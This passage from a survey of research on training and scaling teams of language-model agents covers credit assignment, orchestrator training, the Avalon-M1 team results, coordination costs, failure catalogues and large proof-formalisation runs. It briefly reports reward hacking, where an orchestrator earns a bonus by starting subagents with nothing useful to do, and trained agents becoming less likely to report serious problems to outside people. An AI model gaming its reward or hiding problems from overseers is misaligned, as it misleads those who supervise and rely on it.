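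Credit assignment means working out how much each agent or step contributed. Training with a shared reward skips this. If a team succeeds in two of four attempts and its checker writes "looks good" in all four, training raises the probability of that response twice and lowers it twice, and the changes cancel out. But if the checker happens to be idle in the two successful attempts and runs tests in the two failed ones, training on this batch makes it more likely to be idle. Such errors are random rather than systematic, so they average out over many attempts. A shared reward can therefore work, but it may need a lot of attempts, especially for large teams and long tasks.

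### What would have happened without this member?

Counterfactual credit compares the team's result with the result it would have had without one member:

credit of member *i* = *R*(team) − *R*(team without *i*).

Removing the idle checker's work while keeping the finder's and the fixer's shows how much the checker contributed. The winning attempts still score 1 and the losing ones still score 0, so the checker's credit is zero every time. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) names two earlier methods of this kind, difference rewards from 2002 and COMA from 2018. It applies the idea to prompts by replaying an interaction with and without an agent's query to measure how much the query contributed.

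Judging three members this way over four attempts takes up to 12 extra runs, so the team runs up to 16 times instead of 4. A team of nine would need up to 36 extra runs. The Shapley value, a stricter measure from game theory, averages a member's contribution over every possible smaller team, and nine members can form 2^9 = 512 combinations.

A single rerun may also give a misleading estimate of the checker's credit. Suppose the team succeeds half of the time, with or without the checker, and the rerun starts from scratch. The estimate is then +1 in a quarter of cases, −1 in another quarter and 0 in the rest, even though it averages zero.

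*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that takes little computation and uses two agents. A thinker writes out its reasoning, and a solver reads it and answers. Removing the thinker only requires having the solver answer alone. Removing the solver would leave no answer, so the solver's reward combines the team's result with its own solo result.

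On 500 competition mathematics questions, the counterfactual reward beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points with each of four small models. On AMC23, a much smaller test, three of the models did 10 to 15 points better and the fourth did 12.5 points worse. With another training algorithm, one model scored 2.6 points lower on the 500 questions than with a shared reward. The counterfactual runs also used more compute. Li and colleagues also tried adjusting the reward slightly based on the two agents' ratings of themselves and each other, with equally mixed results.

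### Training one member and freezing the others

Developers can avoid dividing credit among a team's members by training only one of them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this for Kimi K2.5, whose orchestrator can direct up to 100 subagents over 1,500 coordinated steps, according to the company's release page. Moonshot trained the orchestrator but froze the subagents' weights and treated their output like the result of a web search or any other tool. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains that some subagents may do poor work even when the final answer is correct, or good work even when it is wrong.

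The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

*r* = λ₁ × *r*(parallel) + λ₂ × *r*(finish) + *r*(performance).

The first part of the reward is a bonus for starting subagents, because a model that can already work alone tends to keep doing so, as Lee and colleagues' model did before training. This bonus invites reward hacking, since the orchestrator can earn it by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do. The second part therefore rewards assignments that subagents complete. The last part is the quality of the final answer. The weights on the first two parts, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the answer.

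Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps in each attempt, which are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps, although the agents took 53 steps in total. Splitting the longest assignment into two of 15 steps reduces the count to 16, while splitting the shortest leaves it at 31. The training tasks were too long for one agent to finish within the limits, but the prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training.

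Team members other than the orchestrator can also be trained. In *Compositional RL* (October 2026), Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues trained Qwen 3.6 27B to work with three larger, frozen models. The only reward was the score of the group's final answer, so the trained model got the full reward even when it was wrong, as long as the group was right.

Counterfactual credit also needs no extra runs in this case, because the score without the trained model is the same for all four attempts and cancels when the mean is subtracted. Suppose the three frozen models would score 0.25 on a question without the fourth. Subtracting 0.25 from the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 gives 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.75. The mean is now 0.25, and subtracting it gives +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, as before. This may also help explain why Li and colleagues gained so little from measuring counterfactual credit for the thinker.

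Feng and colleagues used three ways of combining the models' answers: LLM-Blender, which ranks the answers and fuses the best ones; a debate; and SLM-MUX, which runs the models in parallel and works out a final answer from their outputs. These are the group's average scores over eight tasks:

| Training of the fourth model | LLM-Blender | Debate | SLM-MUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
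| Rewarded for its own answers | 58.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 |
| Rewarded for the group's answer | 62.0 | 61.4 | 64.6 |

The group reward gave the best result in 21 of the 24 combinations of task and method, and the group never scored lower with it than with the untrained model. Rewarding the model for its own answers sometimes lowered the group's score. On a multilingual knowledge test, it raised the model's own score by 6.2 points, but the group's score under SLM-MUX fell by 3.6 points. In debates, the group reward's average advantage was only 1.1 points.

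A separate experiment suggests why a model's own score is a poor target. Feng and colleagues measured how much worse a group did without each model, using five sets of models and 12 ways of working together. In 12 of 15 comparisons, they found no significant relationship between how well a model did alone and how much it added to the group. The correlations in the other three were 0.29 or less.

### Training every member

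Other methods train the whole team. MAPoRL, from 2025, rewards agents for correct answers and for discussion that corrects or persuades their teammates. MAGRPO treats training the team as a problem in cooperative reinforcement learning, a field that studied groups of game-playing agents long before language models. Some later methods calculate a separate advantage for each agent or each turn. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from September 2026, was trained with the team's result as the main reward, plus a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for taking too long.

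A more direct approach is to put a value on each message. This is hard in an ordinary conversation because nobody knows exactly what the listeners already knew. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this problem with an artificial task. A team has to choose the option with the highest total in a table where every entry is −1, 0 or +1. Each agent sees only some of the entries and can tell the others about them or ask for missing ones.

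The software can calculate how probable the correct option is, given what each agent knows. It calls the following quantity the team's surprisal:

Φ = −Σ log₂ *P*(correct option, given what agent *i* knows).

A message's value is the number of bits by which it reduces this total. Suppose Agent 1 reports that option A has a safety rating of +1, and this raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for both of its teammates. Each teammate's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message is worth 2 bits. If Agent 1 repeats the message, the repetition is worth 0 bits. A question is given the value that a truthful answer would have, whether or not anyone answers.

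An agent could earn this reward by inventing a rating that makes the correct option more probable, so only true statements that the agent has evidence for can earn points, and invented ones lose points. A true rating can also temporarily mislead the team, for example if the best option has one bad rating and the agent reports it first. Such statements earn nothing but don't lose points. A further reward for each agent's private choice and calculations teaches agents to use what they hear.

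Chen, Lin and colleagues trained three small models in this way and tested them on seven unfamiliar tasks in ordinary language. All three improved on every task and shared more of their private information. Their total scores were higher than with the other methods compared, including training in the same environment with only the team's result as the reward. But the exact rewards depend on the table, and there is no formula for the value of a comment about a faulty function in a real software project.

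### When do separate agents learn faster?

A team member with its own weights can learn one part of a task instead of the whole. In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, Su and Wu (2026) work out mathematically when this takes fewer training attempts. They compare one model that writes a whole answer with *K* models that each write one part.

If a task splits into *K* independent and equally hard parts, a team with one specialist per part needs about 1/*K* as many attempts as a single model. For example, four specialists could need 1,000 attempts where one model needs 4,000, because each has a quarter as much to learn and they all learn from the same attempts.

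If later parts depend on earlier ones, mistakes can spread from one agent to the next. The ratio of attempts, team to single model, can then be as high as about

*K*² × (trainable parameters of the team)/(trainable parameters of the single model).

According to the formula, four specialists that together have as many parameters as the single model need 16 times as many attempts, or 64,000 instead of 4,000. The team has an advantage only if its specialists together have less than a sixteenth of the single model's parameters.

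Developers can also pretend that the parts are independent and score each one separately. Let α be the largest possible error this causes in the total score, and ε the distance from the best possible score that they are willing to accept. Leaving out some small terms, the ratio becomes

(1/*K*)/(1 − 2α/ε)².

With *K* = 4 and ε = 0.10, an error of 0.02 gives a ratio of 0.69, so the team needs about 2,800 attempts and still has the advantage. An error of 0.03 raises the ratio to 1.56, or about 6,250 attempts. At an error of 0.05, the formula gives no guarantee, however long the team trains.

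These are limits on how many attempts could be necessary, not predictions of how many a real team will use. The results of small experiments were consistent with the limits. On school mathematics, separate agents learned faster when the task was a string of unrelated questions, and a single agent learned faster when the task was to think and then solve. The theory also assumes that independent parts have their own scores, which means it treats credit assignment as already solved.

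### Avalon-M1: one reward for a whole organisation

The company General Reasoning used a simpler method in November 2026. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained every member of a team on one shared reward and did not try to divide the credit among them.

A task starts with a single orchestrator agent, the "CEO". It draws up a plan and can hire up to eight specialists, such as a data engineer or a quantitative analyst. All of them run the same model, Avalon-M1-Mini, which has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. Since they share weights, the specialists differ only in their instructions and in what they have read so far.

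The agents share files and a message board with channels. They can also send each other direct messages and read each other's logs. New messages reach an agent between its turns, so they never interrupt work in progress. The CEO can wait for messages while others work, and can hire or fire specialists at any time.

The model first learned to use this harness from 38,374 examples written by another model, GLM-5.2. It then went through 200 steps of reinforcement learning on 147 kinds of task, from trading simulations to rebuilding well-known software in another programming language. The main loop works like this:

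1. The software sets a time limit and the number of specialists that the CEO may hire. In a fifth of the attempts that number is zero.
2. The model makes 16 attempts at the same task.
3. The software adds up all the rewards that the agents in an attempt earned. It subtracts a penalty for each specialist the CEO could have hired but didn't.
4. It compares this total with those of the other attempts, and gives every token that any member wrote the same advantage.

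Each update used 200 such groups of attempts at first and up to 900 later. Averaging over this many groups helps reduce the noise of a shared reward.

The time limit gives the agents a reason to work in parallel. Without it, one agent could earn the same reward by working longer. Suppose one agent passes 30 software tests an hour, while a team plans for half an hour and then passes 80 an hour. After half an hour the single agent leads by 15 to 0, but after two hours the team leads by 120 to 60. This only works on tasks that give points for partial progress, so Zarov and colleagues concentrated on those. The limit rose from two hours to just over five during training, which gave teams more time to make up for a slow start. Teams got no bonus for finishing early.

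### Better scores or faster answers?

On 16 benchmarks not used in training, the average score rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after it. This average combines results from single agents and from teams with up to two, four and eight specialists, so it shows that the model improved in general but not whether it improved at teamwork.

Comparing different ways to run the finished model shows the value of a team more clearly. In the matched-tokens column below, a single agent could not submit its answer until it had produced as many tokens as the eight-specialist team. In the last column, eight agents worked separately and the same model then chose one of their answers. The bottom row averages all 14 benchmarks on which Zarov and colleagues tried every method.

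| Benchmark | One agent | Up to 2 hires | Up to 8 hires | One agent, matched tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced olympiad proofs | 23.8 | 43.7 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Hard-to-find facts (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Research reports (DRACO-Internal) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
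| Work in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 52.2 | 56.7 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |

The large team scored 39.0% on olympiad proofs, compared with 23.8% for one agent, but a single agent given the same number of tokens as the team did almost as well as the team. Over the 11 benchmarks on which the team beat the ordinary single agent, the single agent with matched tokens achieved about four fifths of the team's gain, so most of the improvement came from using more tokens.

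A team of eight did worse than one agent on two of the three coding tests and gained only 0.6 points on the third, ProgramBench. Two specialists helped on software repair, and on average they did about as well as the team of eight. Eight separate agents were best at finding obscure facts, where one of the eight often succeeds and the right answer is easy to recognise. They were much weaker on the professional tasks, where dividing the work helps.

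The clearest advantage of the team is speed. Zarov and colleagues estimated how long each method would take if every agent produced 50 tokens a second. The single agent given as many tokens as the team took about three times as long on average. On an olympiad proof, it took 132 minutes and the team took 48. The eight separate agents took 1.8 times as long as the team, partly because all eight had to finish before one of their answers could be chosen. The team produced four to eight times as many tokens as an ordinary single agent on nearly all the benchmarks but took at most 2.6 times as long.

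On EdgeBench, a set of open-ended research and engineering problems, a single agent led for the first 0.4 hours, while the teams were still hiring and planning. After 12 hours, the single agent scored 18.5%, compared with 19.2% for teams with up to two specialists, 19.8% for those with up to four, and 18.1% for those with up to eight. These differences are small, and it is uncertain when teams took the lead.

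The tests show that a team of nine agents can learn without separate credit for each member. They do not show whether training a team is a better use of compute than ordinary training, because Zarov and colleagues lacked the resources to train a single agent on the same tasks with the same compute. Zarov and colleagues doubt that the method would work unchanged for hundreds of agents, because each member's tokens would add more noise to the one shared score.

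### What the teams learned to do

The teams also changed how they organised themselves. Early in training, every specialist usually reported to the CEO. Later, the CEO often also hired a lead. Across 15 kinds of software task, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%.

Unlike typical managers, these leads write most of the code. A lead made twice as many tool calls that produced work as other specialists did, and used 6.5% of its calls for coordination, compared with 31% for the others. Specialists read the lead's log 15 times as often as they read another colleague's. In a chess engine project, the lead reported that 1,150 of 1,270 tests were passing and sorted the failures into three groups, each of which already belonged to a teammate.

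The way teams divided the work changed to match. The share of their opening plans on building tasks that gave each specialist a separate component to write fell from 71% at first to 36% by the end, while the share in which one agent wrote the code and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. Fred Brooks called this arrangement a "surgical team" in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on software projects. It makes sense for code because components written by different people often fail to fit together.

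Peer review became more common too. The share of teams in which at least one agent judged another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and reviewers, verifiers and similar roles grew from 13% to 26% of hires. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to about 60%. But in two of three test scenarios, agents became less likely to report serious problems to people outside the team.

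Coordination takes time away from the task. It took up 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. The large teams with the best scores spent 15% to 20% of their time coordinating. Large teams that coordinated very little or heavily did worse than average.

Larger teams also wrote less code per agent. On tasks with a fixed specification, the amount of code grew as *N*^0.31, where *N* is the number of specialists, so doubling the specialists produced about 24% more code. On open-ended tasks it grew as *N*^0.66, or about 58% more for each doubling. These figures slightly overstate the drop in code per agent because *N* leaves out the CEO, which also writes code. Lines of code are also a rough measure of productivity.

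Zarov and colleagues did not test which of these habits improved the scores. Leads and reviews became common while the model was getting better in other ways, and either could have spread without helping much.

### Would the results hold in another harness?

Some of Avalon-M1's advantage in teams may come from practice with its own tools. Zarov and colleagues put two other models in the same harness, and both did worse as a team of up to eight than as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model, lost 2.7 points on average, and a larger model called Inkling Small lost 5.2, while Avalon-M1-Mini gained 3.6. The other two models had never trained with this message board. Even as single agents, they did better in OpenCode, an ordinary coding harness, than in this one. Running Avalon-M1-Mini as a team in an unfamiliar harness would show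 how much of its skill carries over.

The learned organisation also depends on the harness. Zarov and colleagues gave every team a CEO and penalised it for hiring too few specialists, which partly explains the large teams. The model may also have picked up roles such as lead engineer from GLM-5.2's examples and the human writing in the base model's training data. A hierarchy may form without such training. Anthropic gave a hundred copies of Claude Opus 5.5 only messaging tools, and about a dozen became sub-leads on a task of writing computer-checked proofs. On another task, the same model formed no layer of sub-leads.

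The two October studies give better evidence that trained teamwork can carry over to new settings. Chen, Lin and colleagues trained their models on rating tables and tested them on quite different tasks. Feng and colleagues trained models with LLM-Blender, then tested them with two other ways of combining answers, on two tasks each. In all four of these tests, the group did better with the trained model than with the untrained one, by up to 9.6 points. Training on the model's own answers gave less reliable results in the same tests, and the group sometimes did worse than with no training.

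## What teams gain over a single agent, and at what cost

Avalon-M1's teams got most of their advantage over a single agent from using more tokens. Whether teams of models without Avalon-M1's training beat one agent with the same budget depends heavily on the task.

### Five designs on six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The 2026 revision of the paper covers 260 combinations of design, model and benchmark. The nine models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are the teams:

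- separate agents that never communicate, with software that simply joins their outputs together
- peers that debate in rounds until they agree
- an orchestrator that divides the task among subagents and checks their work
- an orchestrator whose subagents can also message each other (the "hybrid")

Every design used the same prompts and tools. To match the budgets, Kim and colleagues gave the single agent more rounds of work and each team member fewer. The scores below are averages over eight or nine models:

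| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (company analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% (orchestrator) | about 55% (separate agents) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% (peers) | about 21% (separate agents) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (peers) | about 56% (separate agents) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | 35.0% (separate agents) | 27.8% (orchestrator) |
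| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (separate agents) |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (separate agents) |

Judging from the logs, finance and crafting may have come out so differently because the work of analysing a company could be split up. One subagent could read the regulatory news while another searched the company's official filings and a third looked at its operations. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and covered less.

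An agent can craft a stone wall in PlanCraft in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. The orchestrator nevertheless gave the recipe to one subagent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup takes no time and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third subagent did anything useful, and the messages between the agents used up the budget.

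The differences on software repair and command-line work are less reliable because Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each benchmark, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 points for any one model and design. The design with separate agents is also unusually weak, because nothing compares the agents' answers or takes a vote. Its low scores therefore don't apply to the common method of making several independent attempts and picking the best.

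### What coordination costs

Averaged over all six benchmarks, no team did much better than one agent, and all of them were less efficient:

| Design | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Success per token (one agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.00 |
| Separate agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 0.63 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.35 |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 0.32 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 0.20 |

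The last column suggests that the budgets may not have matched well. Kim and colleagues report that all designs had the same number of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per attempt on average. But the team with an orchestrator solved almost exactly as many tasks as the single agent, with a third of the success per token, so it must have used about three times as many tokens in total. The matching apparently left out some of what the agents wrote to each other. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, and they still did no better on average.

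Larger teams need more turns. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724,

where *n* is the number of agents. It gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten, so the number of turns per agent doubles from 8 to 16. With a fixed budget, each turn then has to be shorter. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents have too little room to reason once a team has more than three or four members.

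The formula is based on averages for small teams, but three agents can need anywhere from 11 turns when working separately to 26 when debating. In a test with up to nine agents and one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scores peaked with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in teams building web applications, the tokens used per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, while the total kept growing. This measures efficiency within a team and does not show that eight agents outperform one agent using the same total number of tokens.

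### When one agent is already good

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule that predicts when a team is worth having. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *B*,

where *B* is the single agent's score on the task, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at *B* = 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that level, more agents should lower the score. The rule fitted 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work.

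We should expect some pattern like this, because an agent that solves 90% of its tasks can gain at most ten points from any team. But the exact threshold is uncertain. The 95% range for the first number in the formula runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second number is exact, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. WorkBench is also an exception, because a single agent solved 62.9% of the tasks and the peers still did slightly better.

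The evidence for this saturation is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest when they call it their most robust finding. Their 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark resemble each other. In their stricter tests, which account for this, the interaction behind the threshold is no longer statistically significant. The single agent's score still significantly predicts the team's, but this only means that teams also do well on tasks where one agent does well.

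The full model explains about 37% of the variation in scores. A much simpler version, which uses only the base model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%. The full model is more useful for ranking designs. It picked the best design for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for a random choice, though those configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the fitting data.

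Combining different models did not reliably improve results. On web research, orchestrator-led teams that mixed strong and weak models scored 12.6 points lower than teams using only the strong model. Mixed groups of peers gained 2.0 points, mostly because of their stronger members. The teams that learned discussion strategies from practice problems did benefit from mixing, but their members were closer in ability.

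### How errors spread

A mistake by one agent can end up in the team's answer if nobody checks it. Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and teams with an orchestrator by 4.4. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the logs, of how much extra work the failures cause, not of how many more answers are wrong.

For wrong answers, the relevant ratio is

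(1 − team's success rate)/(1 − single agent's success rate).

With the averages above, this ratio is 0.630/0.534 = 1.18 for separate agents and 0.537/0.534 = 1.01 for agents with an orchestrator. Separate agents fail about a fifth more often than a single agent, while agents with an orchestrator fail about as often as a single agent. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other differences between designs, the larger factors did not help predict scores.

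The designs differ more clearly in the kinds of mistakes they make. Single agents left out information they needed in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. Teams with an orchestrator did so in 8.3%, because the orchestrator combined the subagents' findings. The orchestrator also reduced errors from rounding and unit conversion. The hybrid made more of those errors than a single agent, and its agents failed to coordinate in 12.4% of cases, for example by misunderstanding who had which job, compared with 1.8% under a plain orchestrator.

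### A catalogue of failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted failures by reading what the agents had written. Human experts first worked out a list of 14 kinds of failure, and a language model then applied it to a larger collection. The latest version of the paper covers 1,642 logs from seven systems. The failures fall into three groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
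|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Wrong checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

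Many of these failures can also happen with a single agent, which can repeat steps, drift off the task or act against a decision it has just made. The two kinds that most clearly need a second agent, ignoring its input and withholding information from it, account for only 1.9% and 0.85% of the failures. Measuring how many failures a team adds would require matching logs from single agents.

The teams' logs show where to look for improvements. In one simulated software company, Cemri and colleagues raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points with better instructions and by 15.6 points with a different team structure, without changing the base model. The team still failed most of its tasks. The logs come from older models such as GPT-4o, and earlier versions of the paper give somewhat different percentages.

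The later *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) used the same list and found a different pattern among agents that could consult a stronger model. Their main errors were ignoring the advice and checking results incorrectly. In software repair, agents often ignored advice when they did not choose when to consult. They ignored it much less often in customer-service tasks. An agent can only ignore input it gets, so a team's failures depend partly on how much its members communicate.

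The list also assumes that agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep private records, as agents from different companies might. These agents have no shared conversation history to lose, but a team may never find out that one of its members has the ability it needs, or an agent may notice an error without anyone acting on it.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

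Some tasks need little coordination because they consist of many separate searches. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all received the same instructions. The agents could talk on a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings. Another agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, other agents worked without contact, each searching a part of the code that the researchers assigned.

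With Claude Mythos Preview as the base model, the connected agents found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The separate agents found 21 with 6.5 million, or about 310,000 each. But roughly half of the 266 flaws were outside the core directories, where the separate agents had been told to look. When Anthropic counted only the flaws in those directories, the two methods cost about the same per find. (Even if the connected agents' whole budget counts towards that half, the cost is about 200,000 tokens per flaw, and with only 21 flaws on the other side the remaining difference could be chance.)

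The connected agents found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, with 12 in common. Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because of this small overlap, but the separate search added only nine flaws to what the connected agents found. The connected agents also built their own tools and came to specialise in particular types of flaw. However, they had the advantage of choosing where to look, so a comparison with separate agents given the same freedom would show how much the forum contributed.

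### Eighty agents building one game

Writing a large program together is harder, because one agent's change can break another's. Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. The agents shared a forum and a code repository. They contributed by opening pull requests, which are proposed changes that become part of the program only when someone merges them.

The researchers measured what share of the pull requests the agents merged, and how much they worked on the same files. For each file, they calculated how much of it other agents had written, and they gave more weight to the files in which the agent had written a larger share itself. Suppose an agent wrote 80% of one file and 20% of another. Others wrote 20% of the first and 80% of the second, so its code-sharing score is

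0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

An agent that never touches a shared file scores zero.

Groups of 80 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared a lot of code and merged most of their changes.

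Telling the agents which roles to fill, or making one of them CEO, made little difference. Every version of the game was bad, with an unplayable speed and an incomprehensible interface. From Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, the agents therefore got better at combining their work, but the quality of the result did not improve. In other experiments, Anthropic saw agents all make the same choices or fight over a shared machine, which are problems of group behaviour more than of efficiency.

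### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Much larger teams have succeeded in mathematics. In 1995, Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Rewriting such a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, is slow because even obvious steps must be proved. According to *Prove2Me* (2026), the human project to formalise the theorem has funding for five years.

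In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post by the leader of the human project to formalise a modern proof, explains that the agents instead followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument. This gave them an established route, but they had to divide it into steps that a computer could check and build a great deal of missing mathematics. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of code.

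The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of all the statements still to be proved:

1. An agent splits a difficult statement into smaller ones and adds them to the graph.
2. Other agents check whether the new statements are true.
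3. Any agent can ask the graph which unproved statements are ready to work on.
4. An agent proves one of them in a separate file, and Lean checks it.
5. When all the smaller statements have proofs, the original one counts as proved too.

The second step matters because Lean can confirm a proof but does not detect when agents are trying to prove something false. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a lemma that passed one agent's review on the last day. Another agent worked through a case that the first had only argued about, found a counterexample, and stopped the lemma before anyone tried to prove it.

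The agents were less reliable at planning. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of a major step would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. People occasionally helped set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon, but wrote none of the mathematics.

Keeping the proofs in separate files let many agents work at once but also led to duplication. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project, and the agents redeclared one basic lemma in more than 300 files. The platform also checked each proof separately, so the team had to recompile everything as a single project to be sure the proofs fitted together.

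DAPLab, the Columbia University group whose members built Prove2Me, says that the agents had lost information and duplicated work without the shared graph. The group has an interest in the platform's success, and the failed attempts were not a controlled comparison. Still, the change from failure to success is some of the best evidence that a large team needs a shared record of its progress.

### The same theorem in 28.7 hours

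In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with 1,000 agents, this time without Prove2Me or a researcher giving directions. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, which used an ordinary database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Each agent ran on its own small virtual machine, because a single shared machine had run out of memory or other resources in more than half of the earlier runs with 100 agents.

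| | August run | Later run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of code | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Base model | Similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Starting material | The theorem, public Lean libraries | 60 statements, their definitions, 47 proved lemmas, public Lean library |
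| Coordination | Prove2Me and occasional human advice | Database, one lead agent |

The later run was about nine times as fast, but the extra agents can explain only part of this. It needed a third of the tokens, which alone would have made it three times as fast. The other factor of three came from producing more tokens per hour, about 70 million compared with 23 million. The team had at least ten times as many agents, so the average agent produced far fewer tokens per hour than before.

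Several things could explain why the team used fewer tokens. Its base model was newer. The 60 statements were the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, which gave the team much of the plan that the August agents had to work out themselves. The team also received the definitions, a one-sentence outline of the proof, and the 47 lemmas with finished proofs from the August run.

Martin and colleagues call the run a toy experiment. It shows that 1,000 agents can work on one proof with general-purpose tools, far more than the three or four at which Kim and colleagues saw a limit. Measuring what the additional agents contributed would require runs with different numbers of agents but the same model, statements and lemmas.

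### Ten thousand agents, and sixteen

OpenAI used an even larger team on a problem that had no published solution. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. If all the agents ran throughout, the run took about 880,000 agent-hours, about 30 times the later Fermat run's total.

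It is disputed how much of the approach the agents found themselves. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects how much originality the result shows, but not whether the proof is correct. No comparison shows whether 1,000 agents would also have succeeded, or how long they would have taken.

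A small team can also complete a large project. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. They wrote 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system's kernel for three types of processor.

At first the agents could choose among many small failing tests and fix different faults at the same time. But building the Linux kernel was one big task, and every agent ran into the same fault. They all fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents were no faster than one. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler build most of the kernel's files, while the new compiler built only a random selection. Different agents then ran into different faults and could work in parallel again.

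### What the large runs have in common

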